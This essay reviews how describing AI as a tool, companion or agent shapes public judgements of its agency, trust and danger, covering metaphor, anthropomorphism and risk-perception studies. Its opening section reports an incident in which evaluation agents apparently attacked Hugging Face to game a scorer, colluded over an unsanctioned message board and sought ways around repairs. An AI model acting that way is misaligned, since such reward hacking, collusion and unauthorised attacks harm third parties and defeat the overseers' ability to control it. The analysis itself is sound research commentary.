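In July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation", a phrase that doesn't identify who or what was responsible. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) made the models the subject of the sentence and described them as taking actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

The technical report, published the same day, uses several pictures. Its introduction calls the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the tests. The security section describes the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The alignment section calls the event an "outlier scenario", and gives "subtle misconfigurations" as one reason agents in training sometimes met problems they could not solve as intended. These descriptions suit different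 readers, since a security team preparing for the next attack needs to know what such agents can do, while an engineer repairing a training task needs to know what was wrong with it.

Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* more cautiously puts "motives" in quotation marks when reporting METR's call to study what drives such behaviour.

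News coverage varied even within one outlet. In July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The investigators later found that agents often recognized the attack as outside the scope of their task. By then, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) was calling it a "rogue AI incident" and describing the agents' channel as a "secret messaging board", whereas Wijk and colleagues had called it "unsanctioned". In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main actor is the company, which failed to act on the warning signs. The programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) called the attack accidental, which is accurate if OpenAI is the attacker but an odd description if the agents are.

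The trade press didn't settle on one grammatical subject either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security, whereas SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* made the agents the subject of "colluded". The advice in The Conversation is to replace "AI" with "complex information processing" and keep to verbs such as "compute" and "predict". The SC Magazine UK headline is hard to rewrite under those rules without losing the news that systems meant to be separate had worked together.

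These wordings are easier to compare as predictions. If a misconfiguration caused the attack, correcting the configuration should prevent another. If the agents had motives, they should look for a way around the correction. New trouble began within days of the early July repairs, which favours the second prediction, while the hundredfold drop under customer settings somewhat supports the first. "Rogue" is the hardest wording to turn into a prediction. The agents were rogue if the word means acting without permission, but not if it means having thrown off human purposes, because they were still trying to get a good score on OpenAI's test.

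### Predictions made beforehand

Everyone who has used a picture to explain the incident already knew what happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Evidence E favours picture A over picture B by the ratio P(E | A) / P(E | B), where each probability is what someone using that picture would have given before seeing E. Suppose that on July 7 someone using the agent picture had given the agents a 60 percent chance of finding a new way to communicate, and someone using the tool picture had given them 5 percent. Their finding one on July 8 would then have favoured the agent picture by 12 to 1. If they had given up, the result would have favoured the tool picture by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1.

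After the event, nothing commits either person to a particular probability. The first can say that agents obviously look for other routes, the second can say that a faulty setup obviously leads to trouble, and an advocate of role play can choose whichever character would have done what the agents did. If every picture makes the event look nearly certain, the ratio of their probabilities is close to 1, and the event is not evidence for one picture over another. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wrote that people had long predicted the broad outline, but that he had not foreseen details such as the agents' reasoning or the recruiters who talked others into sacrificing themselves.

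The choice of case also affects which picture seems to predict best. People study the July incident because it was extraordinary, and extraordinary AI behaviour tends to fit the agent picture. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, and only about 1,200 of them used the message board. The tool picture might have seemed to predict quite well in a random sample of runs.

In a fair test, researchers would give advocates of each picture the same facts about a new system, including its training, its instructions and the tools it can use. Before anyone ran the system, the advocates would write down probabilities for the same list of events on which the pictures disagree. The list could include whether the system looks for another route when someone blocks the first, whether it stops cheating when its instructions describe a cautious professional rather than a contestant,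 and whether it does much worse on unfamiliar software than on programs that people have discussed at length online. An advocate of role play would have to say in advance which character they expect the system to play.

Researchers could then score each forecast as (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The earlier 60 percent forecast would score 0.16 if agents found a new route and 0.36 if they did not, while the 5 percent forecast would score about 0.90 and almost zero in the same two cases. One result could be luck, so the test would need many events, including many from ordinary work in which nothing goes wrong. The people judging whether an event occurred should not know who predicted it, and should not have to rely on the model under test to read its own transcripts.

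OpenAI's new evaluation could supply some of the events, since it already compares the same behaviour under different settings. The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, so it could not supply any.

The test should also include a forecaster who uses no picture, only a record of how often earlier models did the same thing in similar conditions. If that forecaster scored best, a company deciding how much access to give its agents would do better to use the record than a metaphor. No such record would exist for a new kind of behaviour, such as hundreds of agents joining in one attack, so a picture might still be the best guide in those cases.

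## Does the picture people are given change how much agency they attribute?

An inaccurate picture of AI does little harm if it doesn't affect anyone's judgement. Anyone who worries about describing AI as a tool therefore has to show that the description lowers the agency people attribute to it. Psychologists were debating whether descriptions affect judgement this way long before today's chatbots, and much of that debate concerned a short text about crime.

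### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) ran five experiments on how metaphors affect reasoning about social problems. To find out which solutions each metaphor should bring to mind, they first asked 28 people online to imagine either a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one, and to say what the city should do. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading, for instance by teaching residents better hygiene. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. If people reason about crime by mapping it onto one of these cases, as Gentner's theory predicts, calling crime a virus should incline them towards social reform, and calling it a beast should incline them towards catching criminals.

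In the first experiment, participants read about crime in the fictional city of Addison. The text began by calling crime either a wild beast preying on the city or a virus infecting the city. Participants then wrote what they thought Addison should do. They favoured enforcement overall, but more strongly after reading the beast version. In the second experiment, the versions differed by only one word, calling crime either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging Addison, and the effect persisted. According to *Metaphors We Think With*, one metaphor could produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. Participants did not notice this influence and mostly attributed their answers to the crime figures in the text.

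These two experiments compared one metaphor with another, so the gap could mean that "beast" made people keener on enforcement, that "virus" made them less keen, or both. Both versions also used other figurative language, describing how Addison's "defense systems" had weakened and how the city had "succumbed", which sounds more like an infection than an attack by an animal. Readers of the beast version therefore also got a little of the virus metaphor.

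In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found that a metaphor influenced people's choices even when they were given a list of solutions to choose from. This suggests that the metaphor did more than prompt a first idea that people would drop once they saw the alternatives. Very few participants thought that the metaphor had mattered much.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up the 2013 experiments and did not find the effect. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) responded with three more preliminary surveys and two more experiments. They found that public opinion on crime had shifted, but that the metaphors still influenced how people reasoned about it. They concluded that researchers need up-to-date opinion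 surveys and carefully controlled texts. The need for up-to-date surveys is plausible, since a metaphor can hardly push people towards a solution that nearly all of them already prefer. But an effect that depends so much on current opinion and the exact materials is probably not large, and researchers can't assume it will carry over to AI.

People may also take metaphors for AI more literally than metaphors for crime. No reader of the Addison text believes that crime is really an animal, but someone who hears that a chatbot is a companion may take this as information about what the chatbot can do.

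### Three videos about language models

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the tool picture directly, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos or none. All three videos lasted just under five minutes, had the same narrator and explained that language models learn from huge amounts of text. The machine video then described how a model predicts the next word. The tool video covered what models are good for and how to get useful answers from them, for example by asking about the top tourist attractions in Paris rather than just about Paris. The companion video presented models as social partners.

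Chen and colleagues based the machine video on Dennett's physical stance, the tool video on his design stance and the companion video on his intentional stance. The match is loose, because the machine video explains how a program chooses words, which is arguably the design stance.

All the participants then rated language models from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable) on 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion group averaged 2.76, while the other three groups together averaged 2.40. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning by about half a point (5.00 against 4.47) and ratings of emotional capacities by the same amount (2.15 against 1.62). It made no difference to ratings of bodily capacities, which nearly everyone said the models lacked.

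These groups do not correspond exactly to attributed agency. Chen and colleagues' factor analysis of the 40 capacities put reasoning and remembering in the cognitive group but intentions and free will in the emotional one. Since the companion video raised ratings for both groups, it probably raised attributed agency too, though the averages don't show by how much.

If the argument about the tool picture is right, people who watched the tool video should attribute less mental capacity to language models than people who watched no video. There is little sign of this. The paper doesn't compare these two groups separately, but its averages imply that the machine and tool groups together scored about 2.38 on a seven-point scale, 0.06 below the 2.44 average of the group with no video. The companion video raised the score by 0.32. Chen and colleagues conclude that the machine and tool videos did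 not change what people believed about the models' mental capacities.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the tool video changed other answers. Its viewers trusted the output of language models more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). They were also more confident than the group with no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70). The tool video seems to have made people more comfortable using language models without changing their view of what the models are.

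The study could still have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the combined effect of the machine and tool videos between a fall of a quarter of a point and a rise of an eighth of a point. Ratings of emotional and bodily capacities were also so near the bottom of the scale that they could barely fall, though cognitive ratings had plenty of room to do so.

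The tool video's content may also have undercut its message. The narrator described a model that suggests hobbies and makes an email more formal on request, which a simple tool like a hammer cannot do. This described a capable assistant working under a person's direction, and viewers could easily have come away more impressed by what models can do. A video that presented AI as passive might have lowered the ratings, but it would also have given a misleading description of chatbots.

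The higher ratings after the companion video may show only that people believed the narrator or did as they were asked. The narrator called language models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares. The video showed the model as a robot, while the other two videos showed it as a labelled box. The survey instructions also asked everyone who had seen a video to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned from it. To check whether this explained the effect, Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and the effect remained. But a viewer who has just heard that a model cares about people could reasonably infer that it also has feelings the narrator did not list. The result shows that telling people an AI has something like a mind leads them to attribute more of a mind to it,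 but it is weaker evidence about the effect of merely using a different comparison.

### Nine months later

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. In both years, the five capacities closest to agency and selfhood (free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness) had an average rating of only about 2.2. The average rating for the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, even though language models had improved.

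Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. Another possibility is that the two samples differed, because the researchers selected the first by how much people said they knew about AI and the second by how seldom they used language models.

The second experiment also tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on a language model. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with the help of responses from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the responses contradicted themselves. For example, one included both the claim that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that the government has banned diving there. Reliance, measured by how often people gave the same answer as Theta, was between 74 and 77 percent in every group. So the companion video made people attribute more to language models but did not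 make them rely more on Theta.

Only the machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Those who had watched it agreed 57 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent across all participants. Learning how models generate text may have made people read more carefully, a benefit that simply calling the model a tool did not bring.

Using Theta may also have undone some of the videos' effect. People who saw the companion video gave language models an average of 5.83 for cognitive capacities if they rated them before the questions, and 5.41 if they rated them afterwards. The drop after the tool video was similar, from 5.33 to 4.79. These results should be read with caution, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable drop when they analysed all the video groups together. Still, they suggest that a few minutes with an unreliable system can affect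 ratings about as much as a five-minute video.

### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Critics of humanlike language usually object to the verbs and nouns in otherwise ordinary articles, few of which call AI a being that cares. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the wording of such articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Their analysis included 815 Americans who were recruited online between January and May 2026 and passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch.

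Hou and colleagues edited the excerpts into a humanlike version and a plainer one with the same substance. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the plainer one, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" that make predictions in the humanlike version, and algorithms that companies use to make predictions in the plainer one. This plainer wording mentions the companies using the system, as advocates of describing AI as a tool recommend.

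Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm, and said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. When they pooled the two technologies, the data favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. On the other outcome, whether AI will become as good as human teachers, the data favoured neither hypothesis.

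The result is less clear for language models alone. The data favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes and gave weak support for an effect on the question about teachers. They were inconclusive on the other five, which included losing control of AI and how responsible the AI itself is for harm. One would most expect these two answers to change if humanlike wording makes people see an agent. The data on recommendation systems favoured no effect on both, which helped move the pooled result towards no effect. But few people worry about losing control of software that recommends films, so those participants may have had little reason to change their answers, whatever the wording.

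The other 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one reading session could change people's views. Afterwards, these participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor for a change of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37).

The first of these changes is more convincing because the question about society was the same before and after, whereas the questions about safety testing changed. This doesn't affect the comparison of wordings, since the questions changed in the same way for both groups. But the 97 readers had no comparison group, so some of their lost confidence might reflect the new questions. Even these articles produced no clear change in views on losing control of AI. Either those views are hard to move or the questions were not sensitive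 enough to detect a change, and both possibilities weaken the finding that wording made no difference to them.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions. Participants used more of these phrases after reading about catastrophic risks. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is lower than the 2.9 they call weak in the next paragraph. For articles about language models, there was fairly strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that humanlike and plain wording had the same effect on how people wrote, so readers do not seem to have adopted the humanlike wording themselves.

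### Wording and trust

Earlier experiments measured trust instead of agency. Inie and colleagues showed 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, eight pairs of short advertisements for fictional AI products. In each pair, one product was randomly given a humanlike description and the other a plain one. Participants chose which product they would rather trust for their own use. They picked the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51 percent share that is too close to even to count as a preference.

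Preferences varied by product. People tended to prefer the humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, both in the first round, when these presented the products as thinking, and in the second, when they presented them as acting. Preferences therefore seem to have depended more on the product than on the kind of humanlike language. With so many products and age groups compared, some of the differences were probably due to chance.

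The forced choice is also weak evidence of how much anyone trusted these products. In many comments, participants explained that they had picked the less bad option, for instance because an app for hobbies could do less damage than one for investments.

Other comments show that the plain wording led some participants to think a product was not AI at all. One assistant was described as running on "artificial intelligence" in the humanlike version and on "automatic pattern matching" in the plain one. A participant who read the plain version wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another praised a legal product because it did not use neural networks. Replacing "AI" with a more technical term to prevent one misunderstanding may therefore cause another.

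Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article emphasized either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Describing it as a precise machine raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale compared with giving neither description. Describing it as warm raised trust by about a quarter of a point, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

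Those gains apply only to the article about risk. For the article about progress, the same statistical model puts the effect of machinelike wording at almost exactly zero. Precision may have reassured readers who had just learned of possible harms, while the others had less need of reassurance. The quality of the answers is also a concern, because nearly three-quarters of the respondents gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. The researchers had to relax their planned rule for excluding such people because it would have removed most of the sample.

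The humanlike wording did increase social presence, the impression of dealing with someone who responds. This is the experiment's closest measure of attributed agency, although a person can find a chatbot responsive without thinking it has goals.

A second German experiment, with 868 people, varied the chatbot itself. Participants talked either to "Kai", which had a human portrait and a warm manner, or to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai but did not trust it more than InfoBot. These results are more relevant to how chatbots are designed than to how they are described.

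These experiments give little support to Bender and Inie's claim that humanlike wording leads people to trust AI too much. Where wording made a difference in Germany, the machinelike version produced more trust than the humanlike one, and Chen's tool video also produced more trust than the companion video. People may expect a tool to be accurate but a companion only to be pleasant. If so, describing AI as a tool could encourage some users to trust it too much.

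### Why a video might work when wording does not

The companion video changed what people attributed to AI, but rewording seven pages of text changed almost nothing that Hou and colleagues measured. This may be because the video was a complete presentation, with a robot on the screen and a narrator vouching for the model's empathy, whereas the edited articles differed only in scattered phrases. Hou and colleagues favour a similar explanation, since their readers responded to what the articles about risk said but not to the wording.

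No experiment described here has directly tested whether a full presentation has more effect than a few altered words by asking both groups the same questions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's finding that a single word was enough counts against that idea, if the finding holds. Pauketat and colleagues' results support it, since their short texts stated outright that an AI was autonomous or sentient and did change what people attributed to it. Those texts were much shorter than Hou's articles, which suggests that an explicit claim matters more than the length or polish of the presentation.

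The studies also measured different things. Chen and colleagues asked what language models are capable of, while Hou and colleagues asked mostly about responsibility, jobs and safety, and never about mental capacities. Humanlike wording could have led Hou and colleagues' readers to attribute more agency to AI without changing their views on those subjects, since deciding that a chatbot can reason gives a person no obvious reason to change their opinion of safety testing.

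Chen's experiments test part of this explanation because they measured beliefs, trust and reliance together. The tool video changed trust without changing the capacities people attributed to language models. The companion video raised those attributions but did not raise reliance on Theta, even though people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models did rely on Theta more. That correlation may exist because people who have had good results from chatbots both think more highly of them and use their answers. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about policy, so their results don't show whether attributed agency affects policy views.

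The third explanation is that a single video adds little to years of earlier exposure. About 86 percent of the people in Chen's first experiment had already used ChatGPT. If most of them already thought of it as a tool, the tool video would have added nothing new, while the companion video would have shown them a picture they had rarely taken seriously. That would explain the lopsided result even if the tool picture has a strong effect, because the group with no video would already have been under its influence. But the result would look the same if the tool picture had no effect. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to show the tool video to people who do not already think of AI as a tool. Chen and colleagues did not ask participants beforehand how they pictured AI.

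Small effects could also build up. Suppose that each humanlike article raises attributed agency by d points, and that a fraction r of the accumulated rise remains when the person reads the next one. After many articles, the total rise approaches d/(1 − r). An effect of 0.02 points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect, would grow to 0.2 points if nine-tenths of it lasted from one article to the next, but only to 0.04 points if half of it did. We can't tell from these studies how much would last, because all of the AI experiments questioned people in the same sitting as the video, article or chat. Chen's second experiment took place nine months after the first but used different people, so it shows that the companion video also works on a new audience, not that its effect lasts.

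## Does seeing AI as an agent make it seem more dangerous?

People feared technologies long before anyone could mistake one for an agent. Early research on risk found that nuclear power stations, which have no goals, frightened the public more than almost anything else. If seeing AI as an agent makes it seem more dangerous, it presumably does so by changing the same judgements that made people afraid of nuclear power.

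### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they are and how many people they could kill at once. Paul Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). Many of the ratings are correlated, and factor analysis reduces them to two main dimensions, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it is involuntary, hard to control, fatal, potentially catastrophic or a threat to future generations. It scores high on the unknown if people can't observe it, its effects are delayed, and it is new both to science and to the people exposed to it.

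Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, but people dread them to very different degrees. Members of the League of Women Voters, one of the groups in Slovic's article, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and X-rays as the 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th, roughly following estimates of annual deaths. Dread accounts for much of the gap, since patients agree to X-rays, whereas a reactor accident could harm a whole region of people who never agreed to the risk. On the other dimension, which runs from known to unknown risks, Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a set of course notes on Slovic's article, puts bees at the known end and genetically engineered food at the unknown end.

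People who see the company's file-cleaning system as a tool would rate it near X-rays on dread, because somebody chose to use it, can stop it and risks only some files. People who see it as an agent would rate it closer to nuclear power, because its operators might lose control of it and the risk would be hard to reduce if the system looked for ways around each fix. The two groups should differ less on how unknown the risk seems. A tool sounds familiar, but nobody can easily observe what happens inside a neural network.

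These placements are predictions from Slovic's theory, and the one for tools could easily be wrong. Most people would call a face recognition system a tool. But when police use it to scan a crowd, the people in the crowd haven't volunteered, and its errors may fall unfairly on some of them, so it could still score high on dread.

Familiarity does not seem to be making AI much less frightening. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. If novelty were the main reason for these views, we would expect at least some improvement.

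### What people compared nanotechnology with

In the 2000s, people had a similar argument about what to compare with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre. Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg writes in *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies* (2018) that analogies with asbestos and genetically modified organisms were crucial in the early debate. She argues that such analogies help people imagine what might go wrong, but also limit what they imagine.

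Carbon nanotubes drew the asbestos comparison because they can be long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. Poland and colleagues (2008) tested the comparison by putting nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In Gentner's terms, the comparison transferred a causal relation between the length of a fibre and the harm it does. That relation gives no reason to fear nanoparticles that are not fibres, such as those in some sunscreens, but a person who hears only that "nanotechnology is the new asbestos" may fear those too.

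The comparison with genetically modified crops was more about society than about toxicity. Companies could take it as a warning that the public might reject their products, and critics as a warning against selling products before safety questions were settled. Crops also reproduce and spread, so people can fear losing control of them without thinking that they have goals. Some of the dread people feel when they see AI as an agent might therefore come from the idea of something spreading out of control, and have little to do with goals.

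The best-known experiment on nanotechnology suggests that neither comparison affects everyone equally. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some received no information, and others read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. The researchers also measured participants' values, in particular whether they favoured hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first.

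Without the information, people with different values hardly differed in their views of nanotechnology. After reading the same text, those who favoured hierarchy and individualism became more inclined to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and those who favoured equality and community became less inclined. Kahan and colleagues concluded that learning about a technology does not by itself make people like it. Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology were more positive about it, but people who already liked new technology may have been more likely to read about it.

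If people's values shaped their reactions to AI in the same way, describing it as an agent might alarm one reader and excite another, and the average would hide both effects. So far AI seems to divide people less. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, found that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In a study by Clearer Thinking, demographic characteristics explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern about AI. But party and demographics are rough substitutes for the values Kahan measured, so neither result rules out a division along those values.

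### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether seeing AI as an agent makes it more frightening, in four vignette experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, searches for information and summarizes it.

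In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently of others. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and starts reading about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, Corion cannot turn itself on and stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants then read about Corion's working day, when its boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

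Participants rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations, on a seven-point scale, and said whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The table shows how the descriptions changed their answers. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Pauketat and colleagues report the last two experiments as shares of variation explained (1 percent and 0.3 percent for the effect of autonomy on harm), so their d values are approximate conversions.

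| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | not varied | no detectable effect of autonomy |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | d = 0.32 | sentience raised it (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | d ≈ 0.24 | no detectable effect | sentience lowered it slightly; no detectable effect of autonomy |
| 4 | 1,451 | d ≈ 0.11 | no detectable effect | no detectable effect of either |

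Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers varied it, but the effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The paper gives the number of people who failed an attention check in one of the fourth experiment's groups as 114, which is probably a misprint for 14, because the paper's totals add up only with 14. If 114 were correct, the imbalance would be serious, since 9 to 22 people failed in each of the other groups.

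Sentience had a slightly larger effect in the second experiment than autonomy had in the first, which seems to contradict the claim that autonomy frightens people more than sentience does. But participants in the second experiment may have been afraid of autonomy they inferred from sentience. They read nothing about Corion's autonomy, yet those who read that it was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale. In the last two experiments, where the text specified both qualities, sentience no longer made a detectable difference to perceived harm. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the third experiment took place after the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI had also changed.

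In the last two experiments, only autonomy made AI seem more harmful, even though sentience raised ratings of Corion's mind far more than autonomy did. These results are also evidence against one popular theory of why people fear AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, the psychologist Iris Berent argues that people intuitively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and minds, which move by themselves. A machine that seems to think violates this division. People resolve the conflict by giving it an immaterial mind, she writes, and then see it change from "faithful servant to rebellious menace". If a mind in a machine were enough to frighten people, the sentient Corion should have been the most frightening.

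The effect is small given how much the descriptions differed. In the first experiment, the autonomous version raised Corion's perceived autonomy from 12 to 75 on the 100-point scale, and raised the perceived harm of AI by about half a point out of seven. Chen's companion video raised attributed mental capacities by about 5 percent of the scale. If the relation between perceived autonomy and perceived harm is roughly linear, a 5-point rise in autonomy would raise perceived harm by about 0.04 points. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that ordinary changes of description would hardly affect how dangerous AI seems.

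The experiments also had no group that read a neutral description, so it is unclear whether the gap between the two versions arose because the autonomous Corion frightened people, because the helpless one reassured them, or both. The size of any reassuring effect matters to anyone worried that thinking of AI as a tool makes people complacent.

### Why more fear did not mean more support for bans

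Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it. This is surprising, because participants who thought AI was more harmful tended to support bans more (correlations between 0.45 and 0.58). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that what people learn about one AI's capacities may have little influence on the policies they prefer.

The effect may also have been too small to detect. If extra fear increased support for bans in proportion to these correlations, autonomy should have raised support by about 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.06 in the fourth. The difference in the first was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. The estimate in the fourth was almost zero, but its margin of error, about 0.1 either way, includes the predicted 0.06.

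The policies were also a poor match for the story. One question was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another was about a ban on developing sentience in AI. A reader who worries about an assistant that ignores its work might want a law requiring an off switch but have no opinion on enhanced humans.

Another possibility is that many people already want AI regulated and don't need a frightening story to persuade them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research showing that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low compared with others. If so, picturing AI as an agent might influence how urgent people think regulation is more than whether they want it, but the questions about Corion didn't cover urgency.

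### Robots that disobey

An earlier experiment, *Can We Control It?* (2017), found a stronger reaction. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people a video of robots and described the robots as either autonomous or not. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary, describing the robots as autonomous made people see them as a greater threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. It also made people more negative about robots in general and more willing to halt robotics research, so in this case the description did affect a view about policy.

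The autonomous robots were supposed to be able to disregard human commands, and Corion drops its assigned goal for a new one, so people in both studies may have been reacting to disobedience more than to agency. This complicates what the studies tell us about seeing AI as an agent. The company's cleanup system counts as an agent because it decides for itself which files to delete, but it is still trying to do what its user asked.

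An experiment would need a third description to separate the effect of agency from the effect of disobedience. It would describe a system that works out its own way to complete its user's task but never changes the task. If readers found that system no more threatening than a passive one, then calling AI an agent would frighten people only when they took the word to mean something that disobeys.

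### The car with a name

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) found that humanlike features can make people trust a machine more, rather than see it as more dangerous. Participants in a driving simulator either drove an ordinary car, used one that controlled its own steering and speed, or used one that did the same but also had a name, a gender and a human voice. Judging by their answers, behaviour and bodily reactions, the third group trusted their car most to drive competently.

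The second and third cars were equally able to drive themselves, but people were more comfortable with the third, which also had a name and a voice. These humanlike features probably caused the difference, because the researchers decided who got which car. Cheng and colleagues' survey also linked humanlike metaphors to slightly more trust, but there the trust may have come first.

Trust in the car and fear of Corion are compatible, partly because participants answered different questions. Those in the simulator judged whether one car would drive well, while Corion's readers judged whether AI in general might harm people.

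The same belief can also support both reactions. People who think a system plans and acts by itself think it can accomplish more, for good or ill, than one that only follows instructions. Whether they welcome that depends on what the system seems to be aiming at. Suppose a is how much people think a system can do by itself, and g is how well they think its aims match theirs, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. If their overall feeling about it roughly follows a × g, raising a from 0.2 to 0.8 improves the feeling from 0.1 to 0.4 when g is 0.5, and worsens it from −0.1 to −0.4 when g is −0.5.

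This is a simplification, but it fits the two studies. The car had one obvious aim, to reach the destination safely, and its passenger shared it. Corion's aims changed with the weather. Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which perceived autonomy made AI seem more competent but less warm. People would trust a machine with a fixed, useful job more if it seemed more competent, and would worry more about a machine with its own plans if it seemed less warm.

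*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a consistent pattern for other technologies: people who consider a technology more useful also consider it safer. If seeing AI as an agent made it seem both more useful and more dangerous to the same person, AI would be an exception. Neither the driving experiment nor the Corion experiments measured both judgements, so they don't show whether AI is an exception.

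### Tool or agent, safe or dangerous

Fear depends on more than agency, so people can consider AI safe or dangerous whether they see it as a tool or an agent. Each of these four views has well-known supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen presents AI as a safe tool in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, see it as a tool that carries risks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI agents can be safe. He wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and has since proposed a design for machines that plan their own actions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose fears Berent mentions in the Los Angeles Times, sees AI as a potentially dangerous agent.

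| | Mostly safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Andreessen: AI is code that people own and control, and it has no goals of its own | Narayanan and Kapoor: people and organizations may use AI for surveillance and to concentrate power |
| Agent | LeCun: machines can pursue goals without any drive to dominate, if people design the goals well | Bostrom: a very capable system might resist human control in pursuit of almost any goal |

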